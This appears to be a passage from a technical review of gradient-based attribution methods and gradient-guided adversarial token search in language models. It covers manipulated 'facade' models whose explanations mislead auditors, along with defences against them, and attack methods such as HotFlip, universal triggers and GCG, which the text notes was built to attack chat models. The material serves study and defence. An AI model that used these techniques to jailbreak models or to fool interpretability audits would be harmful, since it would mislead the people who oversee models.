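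A weaker version of the problem may still be common. Anders and colleagues argue that training leaves the gradient essentially random in directions along which the data do not vary. When they removed those components from the gradients of image classifiers, the maps were less noisy, even for models that nobody had manipulated. If they are right, ordinary gradients partly reflect what the model uses but also contain a sizable part unrelated to it. The facade makes that unrelated part large and determines where it appears.

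### Later work and defences

No one appears to have published a replication of the facade on a current language model, or a detector or defence designed for one. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 50 papers. Only one of the attacks they list targets text, and it alters the input rather than the model. They also found that defences had not clearly addressed attacks specific to language.

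Most of the later evidence comes from images. Anders and colleagues trained image classifiers whose explanations resembled the number 42, while accuracy changed by only about 0.2 percentage points. A single manipulated model misled plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, so integrated gradients do not always resist manipulation as they resisted the facade. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* reports a similar manipulation that also ruined SmoothGrad, although the paper's own attribution method stayed relatively stable. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports changing the explanation maps of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, while preserving its predictions.

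Anders and colleagues propose a defence that keeps only the part of the gradient along directions in which real data vary. This made explanations considerably harder to manipulate, but estimating those directions for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, took 48 hours on four GPUs. They leave language to future work. It is less clear what the method would mean there, because moving a little way from one word towards another doesn't produce text.

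Wang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the suspect model or training a new model to imitate it, in the hope that the facade disappears. They did not test either idea, and both change the model. If the explanation then changes, an auditor can't tell whether the original was manipulated or the fine-tuning changed what the model relies on.

A simpler check is to delete the high-scoring words and see whether the prediction changes, which should expose this facade. Wang and colleagues expect the facade not to affect methods that don't use gradients, such as LIME, and recommend comparing several methods that differ as much as possible. But a developer can design a model to mislead those methods too. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) considers a developer who builds a biased model to look fair under LIME. Baniecki and Biecek describe one such attack,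 in which the model detects the artificial inputs that LIME generates and behaves fairly only on those. Wang and colleagues were unsure whether a single model could mislead every kind of method at once.

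## Do gradients find the tokens that matter in long prompts and reasoning traces?

Relevant tokens in a long prompt usually get slightly higher gradient scores than irrelevant ones, but there are so many irrelevant tokens that they receive most of the total score. In a reasoning trace, where a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, an early token may matter only because it changed what the model wrote next. A gradient computed on the finished text doesn't measure this influence.

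### A password in irrelevant text

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid a short message in a long, unrelated text and asked a model to repeat part of it. In their example, the message gives "Yin" as the password to "the zone of Hagazin", the surrounding text is about a weekend on an island in Maine, and the question comes at the end. After checking that the model answered correctly, they scored every input token for its effect on the word "Yin".

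In this test, a token counts as relevant if it belongs to the system prompt (the general instructions at the start), the message or the question. The hit ratio is the relevant tokens' share of the total score. It is averaged over messages placed between 10% and 90% of the way through the text.

They tested seven existing methods. Two of these, the gradient norm and gradient × input, use gradients, with the probability of the output token as the target score. (Their appendix describes the norm once as L2 and once as L1.) The table also shows AT2, usually the best of the existing methods, which learns from removal experiments how much weight to give each attention head. Their own method, ABO, adds an adjustable bias to the attention each token receives and optimises the biases to make the answer more likely. All figures are hit ratios in percent.

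| Model and prompt length in tokens | Equal scores for all tokens | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | AT2 | ABO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 1,000 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 21.2 | 41.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, 2,000 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 4.4 | 18.3 | 31.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, 3,000 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 12.3 | 25.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, 4,000 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 18.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, 1,000 | 7.2 | 10.2 | 13.6 | 20.4 | 45.3 |
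| Mistral-7B-Instruct, 3,000 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 14.4 | 27.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, 5,000 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 10.0 | 18.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, 10,000 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, 1,000 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 10.3 | 21.8 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, 3,000 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 13.7 | 25.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, 5,000 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 | 17.4 |
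| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, 10,000 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 15.4 |

Zhang and colleagues report that existing methods can put over 90% of the total score on irrelevant tokens in 10,000-token prompts. The two gradient scores put 98% to 99% there. Neither is consistently better than the other, and on Llama-2 with 4,000 tokens, gradient × input does slightly worse than giving every token the same score.

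### How small scores add up

A method can score the password far above every other token and still have a hit ratio this low. Giving every token the same score yields a hit ratio of 0.72% for Mistral, so only about 72 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt are relevant. Suppose a method gives the password, "Yin", a score of 50 and every other token a score of 1. The relevant tokens then total 50 + 71 = 121 and the irrelevant ones total 9,928, so the hit ratio is 1.2%, the same as the gradient norm's.

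With the same scores in a 1,000-token prompt, the hit ratio would be 11.5%. It falls with length only because the prompt contains more irrelevant tokens, each of which still scores 1. To remove this effect, we can compare averages. If m of the n tokens are relevant and the hit ratio is h, the average relevant token's score divided by the average irrelevant token's score is

(h / m) / ((1 − h) / (n − m)).

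For the gradient norm on Mistral, this ratio is 1.5 at 1,000 tokens and 1.6 at 10,000. Between the shortest and longest prompts, it falls from 1.6 to 1.2 on Llama-2 and rises from 1.2 to 1.8 on the DeepSeek model. Misattribution therefore does grow with length when measured by total score, but mostly because longer prompts contain more distractors.

Even so, the average relevant token's gradient norm is at most 2.3 times the average irrelevant token's, which is low compared with ABO's ratios on Mistral of 11 at 1,000 tokens and 25 at 10,000. These averages can also hide a few very high scores, so we can't tell from them how high the password itself ranked.

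Zhang and colleagues also tested the ranking more directly. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured how often the model still answered correctly. The table gives Qwen3-14B's accuracy in percent.

| Tokens removed | Equal scores | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | AT2 | ABO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.0 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 82.3 |
| 50% | 45.5 | 79.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | 81.7 |
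| 90% | 3.6 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 56.0 | 65.1 |
| 95% | 0.0 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 36.2 | 51.2 |

Gradient scores are evidently good enough to choose which half of a long prompt to discard, since performance is about one point lower than when a tenth is discarded. They are much worse at choosing which 5% to keep. The gradient norm and gradient × input differ by less than one point in every comparison, here and on the two other models, so this test gives no reason to prefer either.

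Summing token scores also causes problems when comparing whole passages. One way to trace a model's output to one of many texts in its context is to sum the L1 gradient norms of each text's tokens. *TracLLM* (2025) reports that gradient noise made this approach sub-optimal. Norms are never negative, so noise does not cancel in the sum, and a long irrelevant text can outscore a short relevant one.

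### Do the distractors have no influence?

Zhang and colleagues assume that the surrounding text has no causal influence on the answer, so they treat any score on it as an error. They checked that the model answered correctly, which shows that the distractors did not change the answer. The distractors could still have changed the answer's probability, and testing this would require deleting them and measuring the difference.

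The way attention works makes the assumption doubtful. Suppose an attention head looks for the message, which has an attention score of 8, while each of n distractor tokens has a score of 0. After the softmax, the message's weight is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + n),

which is 0.76 for 928 distractors and 0.23 for 9,928. The distractors contain nothing about the password, but together they take attention away from it.

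Each distractor has very little effect, but together the 9,928 distractors affect the message's weight as much as the message's own attention score does. Slightly raising one distractor's score lowers that weight at a rate of 0.000018, which adds up to 0.18 across all of them. Raising the message's own score increases the weight at a rate of 0.18. The totals must be equal because adding the same amount to every attention score leaves the weights unchanged. For this head, a perfectly accurate gradient with respect to the attention scores would put half its total magnitude on the distractors, and the hit ratio would count that half as a mistake.

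Other results from the same experiments support this objection. When Zhang and colleagues put three contradictory passwords in the prompt, the models consistently chose the first. Adding a bias to the attention on the second message raised the probability of its password from about 14% to about 40%. The answer's probability therefore depends on how the model divides its attention, and distractors take some of that attention. But half is far below 98%, so competition for attention probably doesn't fully explain the gradient scores.

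### Influence through generated text

When a model writes several sentences before its answer, the gradient of the answer is computed with those sentences held fixed. Suppose a prompt contains the number a = 3. The model writes b = 2a = 6, then uses only b to produce the answer, b + 1 = 7. Because b is held fixed, the gradient of the answer with respect to a is zero, even though the model would have written b = 8 and answered 9 if a had been 4.

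The gradient can't follow this route because choosing a token is a discrete step. A very small change to the prompt usually leaves the chosen token the same, so the derivative through that choice is zero, even though a larger change would lead to a different token. The gradient does capture some indirect influence, because the internal vectors at the position of "6" also contain information that attention brought from the prompt, and the backward pass follows that path. It misses only the influence that passed through the choice of token.

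Removal tests miss the same effects if the evaluator deletes part of the prompt but keeps the generated text. Generating a new response would avoid this, but sampled responses also differ by chance.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose passing the scores along from one generated sentence to the next. Their method, CAGE, works with any existing attribution method:

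- For each generated sentence, it scores all the earlier sentences, including those the model wrote.
- It replaces negative scores with zero and scales the rest so that they add up to one.
- It multiplies the scores along every path from the prompt to the output, then adds up the paths.

If A is the matrix of scaled scores, the total influence is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix, A contains the direct influence, A² the influence through one intermediate sentence, and so on.

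Suppose the first generated sentence gets 0.8 of its score from prompt sentence P and 0.2 from prompt sentence Q. The answer gets 0.1 from P, 0.3 from Q and 0.6 from the first generated sentence. Direct scores alone make Q look three times as important as P. Including the indirect path through the generated sentence gives P a score of 0.1 + 0.6 · 0.8 = 0.58 and Q a score of 0.3 + 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.42.

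Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences inserted. They measured coverage, the fraction of necessary sentences whose share of the total score was within 50% of an equal share. Averaged over five attribution methods and four models, CAGE increased coverage by 40%. The gain depends heavily on the underlying method (see table). "Removal" here means replacing a sentence with end-of-text tokens.

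| Method | Llama 3, 3B | Llama 3, 8B | Qwen 3, 4B | Qwen 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, direct | 0.551 | 0.160 | 0.382 | 0.582 |
| Integrated gradients, CAGE | 0.635 | 0.151 | 0.414 | 0.580 |
| Removal, direct | 0.237 | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.230 |
| Removal, CAGE | 0.420 | 0.437 | 0.442 | 0.425 |

For integrated gradients, the gains are small, and coverage falls slightly on two of the four models. Walker and Ewetz also deleted the highest-scoring prompt sentences first and tracked how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in every comparison, by an average of 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on two other datasets. CAGE improved one of the two measures of this drop by 4% to 11% when used with integrated gradients on the arithmetic problems. Walker and Ewetz did not test the gradient norm.

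CAGE multiplies scores along a path, which assumes that each sentence uses everything the previous one took from the prompt. Suppose the model writes "Tom, who is tall, has six apples", taking Tom's height from one prompt sentence and the apples from another. If the next sentence uses only the number six, CAGE will still give some credit to the prompt sentence about his height.

Discarding negative scores may also lose information. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026), which uses integrated gradients to choose which parts of reasoning traces to train on, reports that opening segments often have negative total scores but are typically important for understanding the problem. The method therefore sums the absolute values of a segment's token scores and divides by the square root of the segment's length. This reduces the advantage of long segments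 but doesn't remove it. If the average absolute score per token is the same, a segment four times as long still gets twice the score.

### Scoring the tokens of a reasoning trace

Long reasoning traces take a lot of compute to generate. One way to shorten them is to delete the least important tokens from a model's own traces, then fine-tune the model on the shortened versions. GoGI-Skip (Zhuang, Wang and Sun, 2025) chooses which tokens to delete by gradient norm. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as the L1 norm of the gradient of the answer's log-probability. GoGI-Skip takes this gradient with respect to the token's internal vector at one late layer, rather than its embedding.

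Zhao and colleagues propose a different score, MIST, which combines two measures of importance:

- Necessity is how far the answer's log-probability falls when we set the token's internal vectors to zero.
- Sufficiency is how far the answer's log-probability rises when we give the model only the question and copy the token's internal vectors into the final position.

Measuring these directly would take an extra forward pass for every token, so MIST estimates them at each layer:

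necessity ≈ g · h

sufficiency ≈ g′ · (h − h′)

Here h is the token's vector in the full trace and g is the gradient with respect to it, while h′ and g′ are the vector and gradient at the final position of the question-only run. The necessity estimate is gradient × input applied to an internal layer. MIST sums the estimates over all layers, giving more weight to layers that push the model towards the answer. It then puts the two measures on a common scale and combines them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

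Zhao and colleagues compared the estimates with the exact effects on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, using Qwen2.5-1.5B. The estimated and exact scores agreed on 72% of the top 30% of tokens for necessity and 68% for sufficiency, where chance would give 30%. The first-order estimate is a fair guide to the effect of removing tokens in this model, although it gets more than a quarter of the top tokens wrong.

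In a separate check, they shrank one internal vector at a time by varying amounts. The median fall in the answer's log-probability stayed within about 10% of the linear prediction, which is closer than expected given the cancellation from layer normalisation. The check covered only eight traces and, in each trace, only the quarter of token-and-layer combinations where zeroing had the most effect.

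### Necessary tokens and sufficient tokens

Necessity and sufficiency select quite different tokens. On 100 reasoning traces from MATH, a set of competition problems, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.07. Their top 30% of tokens overlapped by 28%, about as much as two random selections would.

Necessity and sufficiency tests may disagree partly because of redundancy. If two tokens are interchangeable, either is sufficient but neither is necessary. In one arithmetic trace, the necessity test highlighted the numbers in the calculation and the final answer, while the sufficiency test highlighted words about buying and spending. The sufficiency test may also add to the disagreement because it puts a token's vector in a position where it would not normally occur.

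Necessary and sufficient tokens overlap so little that a score can predict necessity well and do no better than chance at finding sufficient tokens. Whether gradients find "the important tokens" therefore depends on which kind of importance is being measured.

### Gradient norm against MIST

Zhao and colleagues collected traces that led to correct answers, used each score to select between 50% and 100% of the tokens to keep, and fine-tuned the models on the results. The table compares MIST with the gradient norm from GoGI-Skip and with TokenSkip, which scores tokens using a separate classifier. The figures are averages over five target lengths, compared with a model fine-tuned on complete traces. "Shortening" is the reduction in the number of tokens the fine-tuned model generates.

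| Dataset and model | Result | MIST | TokenSkip | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy change | −2.4 | −4.3 | −11.9 |
| | Shortening | 21.3% | 20.0% | 8.9% |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | Accuracy change | −1.3 | −2.1 | −9.2 |
| | Shortening | 13.4% | 10.4% | 14.8% |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy change | +5.3 | −4.1 | −6.6 |
| | Shortening | 9.3% | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy change | +1.2 | −2.3 | −3.8 |
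| | Shortening | 10.6% | 13.8% | 7.2% |

The units of the accuracy changes are uncertain because Zhao and colleagues call them percentage points in their discussion but "relative" changes in the caption to their results. If a model's original accuracy were 80%, a relative fall of 11.9% would be 9.5 percentage points. The methods rank in the same order under both readings.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the gradient norm loses far more accuracy than MIST and shortens the output by less than half as much. On Mistral, it shortens the output slightly more than MIST but loses much more accuracy. It also loses more accuracy than TokenSkip in all four comparisons, even though TokenSkip doesn't use the internals of the model whose output it shortens.

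But this comparison doesn't isolate the difference between the norm and the product of gradient and vector, because MIST also uses all layers instead of one and adds sufficiency. On MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B, dropping sufficiency lowered MIST's accuracy by up to 3.4 points. Using only one layer lowered it by 0.8 to 4.6 points, depending on how many tokens remained. The average gap between MIST and the gradient norm on the same model and dataset was 5.0 points, so these two differences could account for much of it. A clean test would replace only the product in MIST with the norm.

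The experiment also involves fine-tuning on the selected tokens, so it measures how useful they are as training text, which may differ from how much the original model relied on them. Training on a fragment that the model relied on heavily might still teach it to write poor explanations.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses gradients to measure how much each reasoning step influences others, then looks for a small core of important steps. On MATH-500, plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients gave cores of similar size. Integrated gradients gave slightly smaller ones but took much more computation. The comparison scored whole steps, which may hide errors that would matter when choosing individual tokens.

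### Edits inside the model

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) compared integrated gradients with removal in two newer models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The models had to judge whether the writer of a personal story had behaved wrongly. In one version of each prompt, the user suggested that the writer was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% on Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% on DeepSeek. A keyword search followed by manual checks found that at least 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses acknowledged the suggestion.

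To find out where the suggestion had its effect, Im and colleagues trained a small network to add a vector, or edit, at every position halfway through the model. When the model receives one version of the prompt, the edits bring its next-token probabilities closer to those for the other version, while the text of the response stays fixed.

Im and colleagues used integrated gradients, with 16 steps and a baseline of no edits, to score each edit by its share of the improvement. For each response, they then set individual edits to zero, testing the five with the largest scores and five random ones, and measured how much of the improvement disappeared. The median rank correlation between score and measured effect was 0.58 on Gemma and 0.68 on DeepSeek. Ranking the edits by length alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so on DeepSeek an edit's length already predicted much of its effect.

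The choice of edits makes these correlations higher than they would be for a typical sample. If the five top-scoring edits also had the five largest effects, the rank correlation would average 0.76 even if the order within each group of five were random. Medians of 0.58 and 0.68 therefore support using the scores to make a shortlist, but do not show that the order within the shortlist is right. The correlations were lower when Im and colleagues tested every edit in ten responses per model. They suspect that most edits have such small scores that noise determines their order.

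They also tried RelP, which multiplies each edit by a single gradient computed with modified backward rules. Its median correlations were only 0.18 and 0.16. Integrated gradients may have done better because it averages gradients along a path, but the two methods also used different backward rules.

These figures don't measure how well gradients score input tokens, because removing an edit differs from removing a word from the prompt. An edit is a vector that a separate network has learned to add inside the model.

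The largest scores often fell on line breaks, indentation and punctuation, as well as on words in the question. To test whether these positions matter without using the trained edits, Im and colleagues copied the model's own internal vectors there from one version to the other. Copying them at both the question and the whitespace and punctuation tokens closed 16.2% of the gap between the two sets of predictions on Gemma and 19.3% on DeepSeek. Across the groups of positions they tried, this had about 2 to 8 times the effect of copying vectors at the same number of random positions.

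Zhang and colleagues regard high scores on common function words and sentence breaks as a basic flaw of existing methods. That may be right in their password test, but a model can evidently store useful information from earlier words in the vector at a line break. That vector may then affect the answer even if deleting the line break would not.

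## How do gradients guide the search for adversarial tokens?

Adversarial tokens are chosen to push a model's output towards a particular result, usually a mistake. A search can use gradients from a single backward pass to estimate the effect of every possible token replacement, without running the model on each one. These estimates are often wrong because replacing a token is a large change. Most methods therefore use gradients only to make a shortlist, then run the model on those candidates to choose among them.

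### Scoring every replacement at once

Suppose we want to lower a loss L by replacing one token in a 12-token text, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. There are about 600,000 possible replacements, and measuring the effect of each would take a forward pass. The first-order estimate is much cheaper:

L(e′) − L(e) ≈ g · (e′ − e)

Here e is the embedding of the current token, e′ is the embedding of the replacement token, and g is the input gradient at that position. One forward and one backward pass give g for all 12 positions, and multiplying these gradients by the embedding matrix gives all 600,000 estimates.

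The estimate is the new token's entry in the one-hot gradient, g · e′, minus the current token's entry, g · e. Since g · e is the same for every candidate at a position, it affects only comparisons between positions.

The estimated effect of a replacement depends on the gradient's direction as well as its size, so size alone doesn't show where a replacement will help. Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, with embeddings (4, −3), (0, 0) and (−4, 3), and a text contains the first of these twice. At the first position the gradient is (3, 4), with a norm of 5. Its dot product with each embedding is zero, so every replacement there has an estimated effect of zero. At the second position the gradient is (2, 0), with a norm of 2, but replacing the token with (−4, 3) has an estimated effect of 2 · (−4 − 4) = −16.

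The version of HotFlip that Wang and colleagues used to test their facade model would fail here because it chose the position by gradient norm before searching for a replacement token.

Finding a useful replacement is also a different task from finding which tokens in the input matter, because a token that contributes nothing may be the best one to replace. In the earlier example on direction, removing token u did not change the score, but replacing it with a suitable word would have raised the score by 3.

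### HotFlip

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used this estimate to find small edits that make text classifiers fail. Their main experiments used a classifier that reads news items one character at a time, so the tokens were single characters. They represent a change from character a to character b as a vector with −1 in the place for a and 1 in the place for b. The slope of the loss along this vector is

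∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a,

where x is the one-hot vector for that position. HotFlip computes this for every position and every character, and looks for the change with the largest estimated increase in loss.

Inserting or deleting a character shifts the later characters in the word, so HotFlip treats it as several changes and adds up their estimates. It then divides the sum by √(2N), the length of the combined vector for N changes, so that longer edits don't score higher merely because they change more characters.

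HotFlip uses beam search to find several changes that work well together. It recomputes the gradient after each change and keeps the b most promising sequences of changes. A search for r changes takes on the order of b·r forward passes and as many backward passes. An exact search would need a forward pass for every possible change at every stage, which is 14,000 times as many forward passes for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70.

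With beam search, HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of news items, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only mistakes made with a confidence of at least 0.9. When they lowered the threshold to 0.5, HotFlip needed to change only 4.18% of the characters on average. The edits hardly affected human readers, whose median accuracy at categorizing the items fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

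HotFlip also trained classifiers on altered texts to make them more robust. The table compares HotFlip's changes with random character changes and with noise added to the character embeddings.

| Added to training | Errors on normal text | HotFlip's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise in the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip's changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

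Training with noise in the embeddings protected the classifier better than training on random character changes, but much less than training on HotFlip's changes. Robustness to small changes in embeddings may carry over only partly to whole replacements. However, the test used HotFlip itself, which favours a classifier trained on HotFlip's changes.

Whole words were harder to attack. To preserve a sentence's meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements that had the same part of speech as the original word and an embedding pointing in a similar direction, and they did not replace common function words. Under these constraints, one or two replacements produced only 41 adversarial examples, which is 2% of the film-review sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. In some of them, the search replaced a positive word in a very negative review with an even more positive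 word.

### Universal triggers

HotFlip finds a separate edit for each text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short sequence of tokens that changes a model's prediction on almost any text it is added to. They called this sequence a trigger. To find one, they average the gradient over a batch of texts and look for the token that minimises

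(e′ − e) · ḡ,

where ḡ is the average gradient at one position in the trigger. This takes one dot product for every vocabulary entry, which was less work than a single forward pass on all the models they considered.

They ran the model with each of several top-ranked tokens and kept those with the lowest actual loss on the batch, rather than simply accepting the token with the best estimate. On a sentiment classifier, testing more candidates greatly improved the results, which suggests that the top-ranked token was often not the best choice.

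Wallace and colleagues lowered one sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% by adding three words, even though they excluded words that express sentiment. One word lowered it to 46%, and ten words to 13%. On SNLI, adding a single word to the hypothesis reduced accuracy on entailment examples from about 90% to 0.5% or less on three networks, including one not used in the search. But on contradiction examples, the best triggers lowered average accuracy by only 8 to 19 points.

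The difference is due to patterns in the data. Some words in SNLI hypotheses occur far more often with one label than with the others, and most of the triggers were such words. On this dataset, Wallace and colleagues could therefore also find effective triggers without gradients, by counting which words occurred unusually often in contradictions. Three words chosen by counting lowered one network's accuracy on entailment examples to between 1.5% and 3.8%.

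Wallace and colleagues also tried a method borrowed from work on images. They moved a token's embedding a small step against the gradient, then switched to the token with the nearest embedding. This converged more slowly than ranking the whole vocabulary, probably because the nearest token after a small step is often the current one.

### When the best estimate is the wrong choice

A small example shows why a search should test its candidates. Let the loss for one token be

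L(e) = (e₁ − 0.2)² + e₂²,

and let the present token have the embedding (1, 0). The loss is 0.64 and the gradient is (1.6, 0). The table gives the estimated and true changes in the loss for three possible replacements.

| Replacement | Step | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | (−3, 0) | −4.8 | +4.2 |
| (0.3, 0) | (−0.7, 0) | −1.12 | −0.63 |
| (0.3, 3) | (−0.7, 3) | −1.12 | +8.37 |

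The candidate (−2, 0) ranks first by estimate. But the loss can't fall by the estimated 4.8, because it starts at only 0.64 and never drops below zero. The step starts in the right direction but overshoots the minimum at (0.2, 0) and ends where the loss is much higher. Running the model on all three candidates would show that only (0.3, 0) lowers the loss.

In this example, the estimate omits a term equal to the squared length of the step, which is 9 for the first candidate, 0.49 for the second and 9.49 for the third. For a step of length t directly against the gradient, the estimated change in loss is −1.6t and the true change is −1.6t + t². The true loss is lowest at t = 0.8, and any step longer than 1.6 raises it above its starting value. The estimated loss keeps falling as t grows, however, so tokens far away in that direction always rank highest.

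The third candidate has the same estimate as the second because the gradient at (1, 0) has no component along e₂. The estimate misses the change in the loss from moving perpendicular to the gradient. In a real model, where an embedding has hundreds or thousands of components, most of the distance between two tokens is likely to be perpendicular to the gradient.

A forward pass can correct the ranking only among candidates on the shortlist. If the shortlist in this example had only one token, that token would be (−2, 0), and the search would find no improvement even though one exists.

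### Greedy coordinate gradient search

Greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG, uses gradients to make a long shortlist of candidate tokens, then tests candidates from it with forward passes. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to attack chat models, but it can optimise a prompt for any objective that has a gradient. One harmless use is recovering the prompt behind a generated picture. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) defines the loss as how poorly a prompt matches the picture, measured with CLIP, because generating new pictures for every candidate prompt would take far too long.

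GCG starts with an arbitrary prompt and repeats four steps:

- It computes the one-hot gradient of the loss at every position in the prompt.
- It shortlists the k tokens at each position with the lowest estimated loss.
- It creates a batch of candidate prompts, each with a single token replaced by one chosen at random from the shortlists.
- It computes the actual loss of every candidate and continues with the best one.

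"Coordinate" means changing one token at a time, and "greedy" means taking the best candidate at each step without planning ahead. Because the third step chooses at random, GCG uses the gradient to decide which tokens to consider but doesn't rely on their exact order.

Another harmless objective is to find text that strongly activates a chosen part of a language model, which helps researchers work out what that part responds to. People who study image models call this feature visualisation, or dreaming. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, did it with Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters. Left to itself, GCG usually produces gibberish, so they added a term that favours text the model finds likely:

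f(t) − λ · H(t)

Here f(t) is the activation that prompt t produces, H(t) is the average negative log-probability of the prompt's own tokens, and λ sets the weight given to fluency. The method, EPO, keeps eight prompts, each optimised for a different λ. GCG is the special case with one prompt and λ = 0.

One neuron responded to phrases that introduce examples. The search found that it also responded to the misspelling "exmaple", and combinations such as "i.e. for example" activated it even more than either phrase alone. These combinations are so rare in ordinary text that searching a dataset would probably miss them. Optimised prompts about as likely as ordinary text reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens of real text.

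Thompson and colleagues also examined how much a finished prompt depends on each of its tokens, by testing replacements rather than using gradient size. At each position, they ran the model on 32 replacements from the gradient's shortlist and recorded how far the neuron's activation fell with the worst replacement and with the best. If even the best replacement causes a large fall, the activation depends on that exact token. If only the worst one does, other tokens would work as well.

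### Where the search gets stuck

GCG changes one token at a time, so it can get stuck at a prompt that no single replacement improves, even though a much better prompt exists. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a two-token word where replacing both tokens would produce a better word, but replacing only one may produce nonsense. The gradient doesn't help in such cases, as the function f = a·b illustrates. At a = b = 0, both derivatives are zero, so the estimated benefit of changing either one is zero, but changing both to 1 raises f from 0 to 1.

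The result therefore depends heavily on the starting prompt and the random choices made during the search. When Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the neuron for examples, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

Gradient-guided search works better from a good starting prompt. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes a search for prompts that make a model produce the same distribution of outputs as an original prompt. GCG did much better starting from a prompt suggested by GPT-4 than starting from scratch, and it also improved considerably on GPT-4's suggestions. This is what one would expect if gradients are useful for local improvements but poor at finding the right region.

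### Comparison with other optimisers

If gradients identify good replacements, GCG should easily beat a search that picks its candidates at random. Williams and colleagues compared the two on prompt recovery, along with several other methods:

- PEZ follows the gradient through embedding space with many small steps, but computes each gradient at the real tokens nearest to its current position.
- AutoDAN builds a prompt one token at a time, combining gradient estimates with a language model's judgement of which token is likely to come next.
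- BLIP-2 writes a caption for the picture.
- PRISM uses a model that understands both images and text to propose prompts and improve them.

Researchers generated ten pictures from each of 100 prompts and tried to recover a prompt from every picture. GCG and random search came close to their best results within about 25 of 3,000 steps, and they did about equally well on most measures. GCG was among the best optimisers on the CLIP score, which its gradients were meant to improve, but the pictures from its prompts were no more like the originals than those from random search.

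PEZ improved more slowly than GCG and random search but ended up ahead of both on image and prompt similarity. PRISM and BLIP-2, which don't follow gradients, usually did better still. For similarity to the original prompt, where 1 is a perfect match, PRISM scored 0.440, BLIP-2 0.397, AutoDAN 0.355 and PEZ 0.346, while GCG and random search scored lower.

All the optimisers found prompts with higher CLIP scores than the original prompts, so the CLIP score was a poor guide to the real aim. That explains why captioning worked better than optimisation. It doesn't explain why GCG, which uses gradients, performed so similarly to random search, and Williams and colleagues leave that question open.

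Testing many candidates with forward passes may explain most of the search's success. Suppose 1% of all tokens would improve a prompt, compared with 3% of the tokens on a gradient's shortlist. With 100 candidates per step, a random search has a 63% chance of including at least one improvement, and a gradient-guided search has a 95% chance. With 500 candidates, the chances are 99.3% and almost 100%. Williams and colleagues tested 512 candidates per step, so a shortlist with three times the share of improving tokens might barely have changed the results. The same advantage would matter more where improvements are rarer or forward passes take more compute.

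The ranking of optimisers also depends on the task. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), a paper on recovering a language model's exact input from its output, cites an experiment in which GCG outperformed PEZ at finding inputs that trigger a model's hidden behaviour. On image prompts, PEZ outperformed GCG.

### How good is the shortlist?

*Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient rankings of tokens with exhaustively measured rankings. The overlap was 0.50 to 0.52, barely above the 0.50 for random rankings. Gradient-guided search still progressed further per step than random search, although each step took 85% longer. A weak ranking can help because a search needs only a few good candidates at each step, and small advantages accumulate over hundreds of steps.

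*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) looked more closely at where the good candidates are when doing feature visualisation in Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters. The targets were latents from sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's internal vectors into many directions, each ideally standing for one concept.

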